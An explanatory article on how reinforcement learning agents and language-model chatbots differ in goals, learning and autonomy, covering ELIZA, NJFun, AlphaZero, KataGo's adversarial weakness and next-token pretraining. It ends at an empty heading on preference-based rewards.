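# Reinforcement learning agents and language-model chatbots: how they differ in goals, learning and autonomy

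## What a chatbot, a language model and a reinforcement learning agent are

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go. A language-model chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that holds a conversation by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

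People usually contrast chatbots and reinforcement learning agents by their goals (what training pushed them towards), their learning (when and from what they learn) and their autonomy (how much they do without a person's direction). These differences are real, but the categories overlap, because "chatbot" describes a role, that of a conversation partner, while "reinforcement learning" describes a way of learning. Today's chat assistants fit both categories, since their developers train them first on text and then with rewards.

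### The agent and its environment

A reinforcement learning agent works in a loop. It observes its situation, takes an action, and then receives a new observation and a single number, the reward. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, which may be a board game, a chemical plant or a person on the telephone.

An agent's environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, even if it is inside the same physical body. A robot's motors and battery are therefore usually part of the environment. The reward calculation is too, because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would no longer have a task.

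An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a small problem the policy can be a table with one row per situation, while in large problems it is a neural network. The agent learns by changing its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. In supervised learning, each training example comes with its correct answer, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find good actions by trying them. If it always repeats the best action so far, it may never find a better one, but trying other actions risks losing some reward.

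A reward covers one step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. For example, a robot that collects empty drink cans might earn 1 for each can and lose 3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. When its battery is low, searching for more cans might bring rewards of 1, −3 and 1 over the next three steps, while recharging might bring 0, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the return from searching is 1 − 2.7 + 0.81, or −0.89, and the return from recharging is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. Recharging has the higher return, although it earns nothing at first. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot should keep searching until the battery fails.

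Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, and start over after each one. Others, like running a refinery, have no natural end. In those tasks, the discount factor also keeps the sum of rewards finite. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the reward the designer chooses. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If the designer also rewards capturing pieces, the agent may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

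### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The kettle is", a model might give "boiling" a probability of 0.3 and "jealous" one very close to zero. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines language models more broadly, as giving probabilities to whole sequences of words. For the models behind most chatbots, the two descriptions are equivalent, because the probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, and so on.

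The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. In the basic procedure, a 300-token reply takes 300 rounds.

A neural network produces these probabilities, and its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of weights or more. They start out random, so the model's predictions are useless before training. In the first, general stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous collection of existing text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is already in it. A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Given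 a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chat assistant with further training.

Deployment means putting the trained model into use, after which its weights normally stop changing. A conversation can still alter what the model writes, because the model reads the whole conversation each time it produces a token. If a user shows it three examples of a made-up code, it may well continue the code correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* that it changes none of the model's parameters (another word for weights). A new conversation therefore starts without the code, unless the product has stored notes about it and supplies them again.

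Writing text one token at a time is much like the agent's loop. Pternea and colleagues note that text generation can be treated as a series of decisions, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. This describes any language model generating text, and it later allows developers to train one with rewards. Pretraining is still not reinforcement learning, because the model's predictions don't affect what it is shown next. The next word in the passage is the one the human author wrote, whatever the model predicted.

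### Scripts, and why a language model is not one

Most histories call ELIZA the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. It involves no learning, and its method is simple enough to follow by hand. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me".

The program scans the sentence for keywords, each of which has its own list of rules. If it selects "you" in "It seems that you hate me", one rule it can apply is the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The pattern divides the sentence into four parts, "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then puts the third part in place of the 3 in the pattern's template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), and replies "What makes you think I hate you". It copies the word "hate" from the input but contains nothing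 about hatred. If the user typed only "It seems that you hate", the pattern would fail because there is no "me", and the program would try another.

ELIZA ranks its keywords, so a higher-ranked word late in a sentence can displace a lower-ranked one before it. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum called a set of keywords and rules a script and kept it separate from the program, which allowed people to write scripts in Welsh and German too. The famous script imitates a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because a therapist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

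ELIZA could improve only if someone edited it. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got the original code running again in December 2024 and found a complete "teaching" mode in it, which Weizenbaum had mentioned only in passing. The user types a plus sign, the program prints "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME", and the user adds or rewrites rules. In one session they gave ELIZA a rule for "hi" and then typed "hi to all my friends". The program answered "YOUR FRIENDS", because the keyword "my" ranked higher than "hi". The new rule worked after they raised the rank of "hi" to 9.

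Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into how people and machines converse and misinterpret each other, not as a chatbot. The word "chatbot" dates only from the mid-1990s. Later writers applied it to ELIZA because of what the program does, regardless of how it works inside, and the word is still broad enough to cover both a bank's menu of prepared answers and Claude.

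A language model computes its replies from its weights, without a script in Weizenbaum's sense. Nobody writes the replies or the rules for assembling them, and the network contains no list of sentences to choose from. The weights turn any input text, including a sentence no one has typed before, into probabilities for the next token, so the model doesn't need a stock remark for when a keyword is missing. The program usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

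Many people misunderstand how chatbots produce their replies. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a survey that asked Americans what an AI tool does when it answers a prompt. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

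A chatbot can seem scripted because developers write instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, and because it may turn down a certain kind of request in nearly the same words every time. But the instructions are more input to the same calculation. They shift the probabilities of what the model writes, and the developer cannot tell from them what it will write. The idea that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is sometimes half right, because many assistants now run web searches and models can reproduce passages that occurred often in their training text. Even with a search result, though, the model composes its reply token by token and can get the result wrong.

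### A chatbot that learned from reward

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning some twenty years before ChatGPT. The chatbot, NJFun, was a telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It tried to get an activity, a place and a time of day from the caller, asking for each at most twice. It then searched its database, leaving open any of the three it had failed to get. Its speech recogniser made frequent mistakes; for example, when one caller asked for a historic site, NJFun asked whether the caller wanted to go to a zoo.

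The designers wrote NJFun's prompts by hand but let the system learn two kinds of choice on which experts disagreed. It could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one whose answer is easier to recognise. Once it had an answer, the system could confirm it with the caller or move on. These choices arose in 42 situations with two options in each, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, too many for any team to test one by one.

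The callers were NJFun's environment. The situation was a summary of the call in seven features, including the recogniser's confidence and the number of times NJFun had already asked. Each call was an episode. The reward came only at the end of the call and was +1 if the database query matched the caller's assigned task in all three respects and −1 otherwise.

For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls, in which NJFun chose at random wherever it had a choice. From the records the team counted how often each action in each situation led to each possible next situation. They could then compute the value Q of every action:

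Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The value of action a in situation s is the immediate expected reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. Several situations s′ might come next, so the sum weights each by its probability P. The computer repeats the calculation until the values settle, so that a reward at the end of a call also affects the value of the opening question. The team set γ to 1 after finding that the choice made little difference. The learned policy takes the action with the highest value. For NJFun, this meant starting with the open question, becoming more directive if it had to ask again, and checking mainly the answers recognised with low confidence.

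Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the system with this policy in place. The share of calls that ended in exactly the right query rose from 52% to 64%. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, since the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement was significant on a measure that gave credit for partly correct queries. The gain came from callers with some practice. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on their third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could be chance. The reward was based on task completion rather than caller satisfaction, and callers' ratings of the service did not change significantly.

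NJFun was a chatbot with scripted lines, and it had learned from reward when to use them. A system that learned by reinforcement does not necessarily keep learning in use. NJFun had stopped learning by the time of the test, and its policy stayed the same throughout the test calls. Singh and colleagues remark that the system might need retraining if most of its users turned out to be novices.

### Five systems compared

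The word "agent" has also changed meaning. In reinforcement learning it means the learner in the loop. In the AI industry it now mostly means a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and such a system may not learn anything while it works. Plaat and colleagues distinguish agents from plain models by their autonomy. A plain model produces output only in response to input, while an agent acts with some independence.

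Because these labels are so loose, it is safer to compare systems by what their makers optimised them for, whether they learn in use, and who starts and stops them. The table does this for ELIZA, for a language model before and after its training as an assistant, and for two systems that learn from reward in very different settings. One is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The other is a code-completion model like the one in Cursor, a code editor whose makers update the model based on which suggestions users accept.

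| System | What its makers optimised it for | Does it learn in use? | Who starts and stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Nothing; a person wrote the rules | No, though a person can edit the script | The user types a line; the program answers once and waits |
| Pretrained language model | Predicting the next token of existing text | Not in its weights; examples in the prompt affect only the text that follows | Whoever supplies the text; it stops at an end marker or a length limit |
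| Current chat assistant | Next-token prediction, then rewards based on people's preferences (RLHF) and on results that a program can check (RLVR) | Normally not in its weights; stored notes may carry over to later conversations | A user or another program sets the task; the assistant may take many steps before it ends its turn, and the user can interrupt |
| AlphaZero | Winning, with a reward for the result of each game | No; it learned from self-play in training, and its weights stay fixed in matches | People set up the game; the rules end it |
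| Code-completion model updated from its users' choices | Next-token prediction, then a reward for suggestions that users accept | Yes, in rounds: the developer trains on recent choices and releases a new version | The programmer's typing triggers each suggestion; the programmer accepts or ignores it |

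## Learning from reward: how game-playing systems are trained

NJFun's designers could list the 42 situations where it had a choice and count what happened in each. Nobody can do this for Go, which has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms. Most positions a Go program encounters are new to it, so it has to apply what it learned in one position to others like it. Most game-playing systems do this with neural networks and improve the networks by playing, sometimes for the equivalent of thousands of years.

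### Estimating values step by step

An agent can judge an action by the situation it leads to. The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. It could estimate this by playing many episodes to the end and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

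Here the agent has moved from s to s′ and received the reward r. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, usually slightly better than the old one because it includes a reward the agent actually received. The brackets hold the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The agent multiplies this difference by a fraction α (alpha), called the learning rate, and adds the result to the old estimate.

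Suppose an agent walks from A to B and then to the end. It gets nothing for leaving A and a reward of 1 for leaving B. The values of A and B both start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The end has a value of 0, since no reward follows it.

In the first episode, the step from A changes nothing, because V(A) = 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0. The step from B gives V(B) = 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. In the second episode, B already has a nonzero value when the agent leaves A, so V(A) = 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225, and then V(B) = 0.5 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0.5] = 0.75. A third episode brings the values to 0.45 and 0.875. After many more episodes, they approach the true returns of 0.9 and 1.

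The reward affects B first and A only one episode later. In a game of 200 moves, this backward spread is slow. If the agent had waited until the end and used the actual return, V(A) would have risen to 0.45 in the first episode. But the returns of long games are noisy, since a blunder 100 moves after a good opening can lose the game. Many systems therefore combine the two methods.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't need the probability of each next situation, which NJFun's team had to work out from its 311 calls. An agent that has to choose between actions can apply the same idea to the value of each action:

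Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Researchers call this Q-learning. When a neural network supplies the values instead of a table, the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference in the brackets.

### Changing the policy directly

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The agent acts, and the training program compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent expected. If the return was higher, the program changes the weights to make that action more probable in that situation. If it was lower, the program makes the action less probable. For a policy π with weights θ (theta), the update is:

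θ ← θ + α(Gₜ − b)∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Gₜ is the return after time t, and the baseline b is the expected return, often an estimate of V(sₜ). The last part, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. Any single update may lower the expected return, but on average the updates raise it.

For example, suppose a policy has two actions, left and right, and gives each a score of 0, which makes them equally probable. The agent goes left and gets a return of 1, when the expected return was 0. With α at 0.5, the update raises the score of "left" to 0.25 and lowers the score of "right" to −0.25. The probability of going left rises from 50% to about 62%. If the return had been −1, the probability would have fallen to about 38%.

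The program can learn without being told which action was best. It needs many episodes, however, because one return is weak evidence about any one of the actions before it. The update works for any policy that gives probabilities, so developers can also use it on a language model.

Both kinds of method learn only from actions that the agent tries, so designers have to make it explore. The simplest way is to have it act at random some of the time, say once every ten steps, and otherwise take the action with the highest value. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions explores without these added random steps, as long as it doesn't put nearly all the probability on one action too early. To prevent that, designers often add a term to the training objective that keeps the probabilities spread out, then weaken it over time.

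In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe how sensitive training can be to how fast the term is weakened. Ataraxos, their program for the board game Stratego, stayed a poor player when they weakened the term too cautiously. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety. After that, it had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit.

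### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

Before each move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, simulating hundreds of continuations from the current position. In each simulation, it favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program credits that value to the moves that led there. The program then calculates the share of simulations, n, that went through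 each possible next move. This share is usually a better guide than the network's initial probability, p, because it takes later positions into account.

The program picks its move according to these shares, and the same network then plays the other side. This is self-play. To make the program explore, the team added random noise to the network's move probabilities. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position from the game then becomes a training example, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

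l = (z − v)² − Σ n log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is a sum over all moves, and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares from the search. The third discourages very large weights.

Suppose the network gave three moves the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and predicted a result of 0.2. The search then spent 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of its simulations on those moves, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second is about 0.99, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's fractions. Training therefore pushes the network to favour the first move and to predict a better result in positions like this one.

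After the network learns from the search results, the next search starts from better estimates and finds even better moves. The training step is similar to language-model pretraining, except that AlphaZero's targets come from its own games and improve as it does.

The team trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million.

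Stockfish's developers objected to the match conditions, such as the fixed minute per move and the single gigabyte of memory for positions Stockfish had already analysed. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match, played under conditions closer to those of a tournament. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

### From backgammon to StarCraft

Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used self-play and temporal-difference learning to train TD-Gammon, a small neural network that played backgammon almost as well as the best human players. The dice helped by producing varied positions, so the program needed no special method of exploration.

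DeepMind's DQN, described in *Nature* in 2015, combined Q-learning with a much larger network. It learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. It stored its past steps and trained on random samples of them, which made learning more stable. DeepMind used the same settings for every game but trained a new network for each.

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved by a policy gradient in games against earlier versions of itself, and it used the results of self-play to train a second network to judge positions. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, remarks that most of the pieces would be familiar to students in a reinforcement learning class. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. The following year, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games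 and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are harder than Go in that players act in real time, see only part of the map and have far more possible actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games of StarCraft. It then trained in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2, learned by a policy gradient method without human games. It beat the world champions in April 2019.

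The table shows how much play some of these systems needed, along with three later ones.

| System | Game | Learned from human games? | Play during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | Backgammon | No | About 1.5 million games |
| DQN (2015) | Atari | No | About 38 days of play for each game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Yes, about 30 million positions | About 30 million games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | No | 4.9 million games in three days |
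| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | No | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Yes, 971,000 recorded games | Up to 200 years per agent in its first version |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | No | About 45,000 years, in ten months |
| MuZero (2019) | Atari, chess, shogi and Go | No | About 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or over ten years |
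| DreamerV3 (2023) | Minecraft, among many others | No | 100 million steps, or about two months |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | No | 163 million games |

A person needs far less practice. DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

### Learning a model of the game

AlphaZero can look ahead only because its programmers gave it the rules. MuZero has to learn a substitute for them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the screen or the board into a set of internal numbers, then predicts how those numbers will change after each possible move. The numbers only have to support good predictions of what the search uses, such as the policy and the value, so they need not depict the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and beat the previous best results on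 Atari games, where it searched without a supplied simulator.

DreamerV3 instead uses its model for practice. It learns to predict how its situation will develop, including the rewards, and then trains inside these predictions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the policy learns from imagined sequences of compact internal states, without needing to produce the pixels. The agent still needs real steps to learn the model, but it can reuse what it learned in a lot of imagined play.

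*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and reported that the program handled more than 150 tasks without any change in its settings. It was also the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Finding a diamond takes a long series of steps, such as gathering wood and making the right tools, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) cautions that the program completes the task only occasionally.

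Learned models have made the biggest difference where real experience is scarce. *World Models* (2026), a survey, covers five years of programs that were each limited to 100,000 steps in an Atari game, or about two hours of play. Scores rose from one program to the next.

Ataraxos, the newest comparable system, reduced the amount of play needed for training in another way. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, so the program must choose moves without knowing what most of its opponent's pieces are. One network arranges Ataraxos's pieces, another moves them and a third predicts the identities of the hidden pieces. The first two learned from the results of self-play. The third learned by comparing its predictions with the pieces' true identities, which are on record after each self-play game.

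Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors a week and cost a few thousand dollars. It used about a thirtieth of the games and a five-hundredth of the computing cost of an earlier program that had fallen short of the best humans. Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. All three of its networks are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots. The one that arranges the pieces places them one at a time, much as a language model writes tokens. Ataraxos differs from a chatbot far more in its training and the actions available to it than in its kind of network.

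### Control of physical systems

Reinforcement learning has also worked outside games, most often where engineers can build a good simulator. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a learned policy had controlled a tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place in the hope of producing fusion energy. The policy read the machine's sensors and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The reward depended on how closely the plasma's current, position and shape matched the targets.

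The policy learned entirely in simulation and then ran on the real machine without further training. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used reinforcement learning to train a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The controller adjusted the plasma to avoid an instability that a second network predicted up to 300 milliseconds ahead.

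Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the stratospheric balloons that Loon used to provide internet access. The balloons can't steer sideways, so the controller had them rise, sink or stay at their height to find a wind blowing in the right direction. It was rewarded for keeping a balloon near a ground station. The controller did better than Loon's previous one in a 39-day test over the Pacific.

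No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy may come to depend on the simulator's errors. Engineers therefore often vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next. 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), a Chinese article on robots that play ball games, describes an example in LATENT, a system for humanoid robots that play tennis. LATENT takes basic movements from fragments of human play and learns in simulation to combine and correct them. During training, the ball's bounciness varies between 0.71 and 0.79 and the air resistance between 0.01 and 0.04, so the policy can't rely on a single value for either.

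At the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot that used this system kept up three rallies of more than 20 exchanges each with a human player. The engineers still had to decide which physical quantities to vary and by how much, but they did not have to write the robot's footwork or swing by hand.

Researchers are now building shared simulators for harder problems. Nature's *乱流の制御*, a research highlight in Japanese, describes HydroGym, a platform where agents can learn to control turbulent flows, including the flow around a wing.

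### What "narrow" means

People often call these systems narrow, a word that fits the trained networks better than the training methods. AlphaZero used the same method, with almost the same settings, to learn three games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DreamerV3 also learns each kind of task from scratch, though its settings stay the same.

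The designers of a game-playing system fix its possible actions in advance. AlphaZero's chess network can choose only chess moves, so training could not teach it to offer a draw, ask a question or search the web. A language model's actions are tokens, which it can use to write a chess move, a letter or a computer program.

The designers also supply the reward. In Go this is easy, because the rules define who has won and the program can easily check the result. For the tokamak, the team had to express the goal of a stable plasma as a formula, and there is no such formula for a good condolence letter.

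The simulator matters mainly because it lets the program learn from so many games. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in a week of training. At half an hour per game, one person playing without a break would need more than 9,000 years. A simulator can also run many games in parallel, restart any of them from a chosen position and let the program lose without harm. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a simulator, and they recommend it for problems where people can build fast and accurate ones. An agent that learns its own model of the environment depends less on a simulator, but it still needs enough safe experience to learn that model.

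A system can be narrow in all these ways and still find something new. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that commentators thought no human would choose. Dean notes that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, concludes from such cases that programs trained by reward can invent new knowledge. The collection contains only surprises, so it cannot show how often this happens. But move 37, at least, was not copied, since the human games in AlphaGo's training made it look very unlikely.

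### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned by self-play and chooses its moves with a tree search. It plays far better than any human, yet it has a weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacking program played against it repeatedly and learned only from its own moves.

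The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a good Go player. In its best-known attack, it leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker needed no further training for the attack to work against other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

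Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer was already using the first, which started a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had taken, it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the original attack.

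More search did not remove the problem either. Another attacker won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move and needs only about 64 for superhuman play.

For the second defence, the team alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5% as much training as the defender still won 81% of its games at 512 simulations per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which examines small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, but that program lost to the same kind of attack.

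This last result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays against itself may never encounter certain positions, because neither side gains by creating them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a comparable program without self-play.

KataGo is still strong in ordinary play, despite the attacks. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had a two-stone head start in the last two games and won the deciding one by 11.5 points. Even with that help, many in the Go world had expected Shin to win one game at most. But KataGo's high average level does not guarantee that it will play well in positions that its training never covered.

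### Learning stops when training ends

KataGo didn't learn from its defeats because its weights were fixed, so the same attack kept working. It could improve only through more training, as when its developer added positions from two newer attacks to the training data in February 2024.

Ataraxos was also fixed during its match. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, notes that Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses throughout the series. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

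Before each move, Ataraxos makes a calculation that closely resembles learning. It generates many possible identities for the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well. But the shift applies only to that decision, and the program starts the next game with its network weights unchanged.

Most of the systems in this section, like NJFun in its test calls, did not learn while in use. OpenAI Five and the tokamak controller, for example, had fixed weights when they played an opponent or controlled a real machine. Learning from reward and learning in use are separate properties. A language model whose developer kept training it on each day's news would learn in use without receiving any reward.

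## Learning from text and then from reward: how a chat assistant is trained

AlphaZero could start from random weights because every game, however badly played, ended in a result it could learn from. This wouldn't work for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish, so a model that picked tokens at random would practically never earn a reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they compare language models with game players. Developers therefore train a chat assistant on human text first and introduce rewards once it can write sensible answers.

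### Learning to predict text

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a loss called cross-entropy. For one token, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

Suppose a model is given the text "The kettle is" and assigns "boiling" a probability of 0.3. If the next word is "boiling", the loss is 1.20, using natural logarithms. The loss would be 0.51 at a probability of 0.6, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero only at 1.

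Training reduces the average loss over all the tokens in the collection. If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, their losses are 1.20, 0.69 and 0.11, and the average is 0.67. Researchers often convert this average into a perplexity by raising e to that power. Here the perplexity is 1.95, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

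The average loss can't reach zero, because people continue the same words in different ways. If "boiling" follows "The kettle is" in 30% of cases, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "boiling" a probability of 0.3. Cross-entropy therefore pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text, including common mistakes, whereas a reward pushes it towards whichever output scores highest.

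The update still resembles a policy gradient, except that a human author chose each token and all tokens count equally instead of being weighted by a return. The blog post *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the difference in terms of data. Pretraining uses a fixed external dataset, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. Data produced by the current version of a policy is called on-policy.

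After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations in which a person or a stronger model wrote the assistant's replies. They use the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, so the model is still learning to imitate text. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer a question instead of following it with more questions.

### Why imitation fails on long tasks

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes an experiment that Stéphane Ross ran around 2009, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross played SuperTuxKart, a free racing game, while a program recorded the screen and the buttons he pressed. He then trained a neural network to predict which buttons he would press. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side of the track and fell off.

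Ross played well and stayed near the middle of the road, so the recordings contained few examples of steering back from the edge. Any small error took the car into a situation that was rare in the recordings, where the network was more likely to make another error.

Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, proved that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator makes an error in 1% of steps in familiar situations. It has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. If the first error leaves it lost for the rest of the task, it spends an average of 0.53 steps off course in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task. Doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. If the imitator recovered from each error at once, doubling the length would only double that number.

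The square is a worst case. A writer can correct a mistake in the next sentence, and human text contains many such corrections for a language model to imitate. Understanding AI nevertheless blames compounding errors for the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs from 2023 that prompted GPT-4 repeatedly to carry out long projects. GPT-4 could write a reasonable list of tasks, but it often made a small early mistake and became more and more confused. The explanation fits what users saw, but nobody tested it against alternatives such as a plain lack of ability.

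Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place, then training it on these corrections. After a few laps it stayed on the track. The method, called DAgger, works because the training data comes from situations the learner gets itself into. But people could not write a correction for every mistake a language model might make. Rewards take less work to provide because they only require grading what the model did.

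### Turning preferences into a reward

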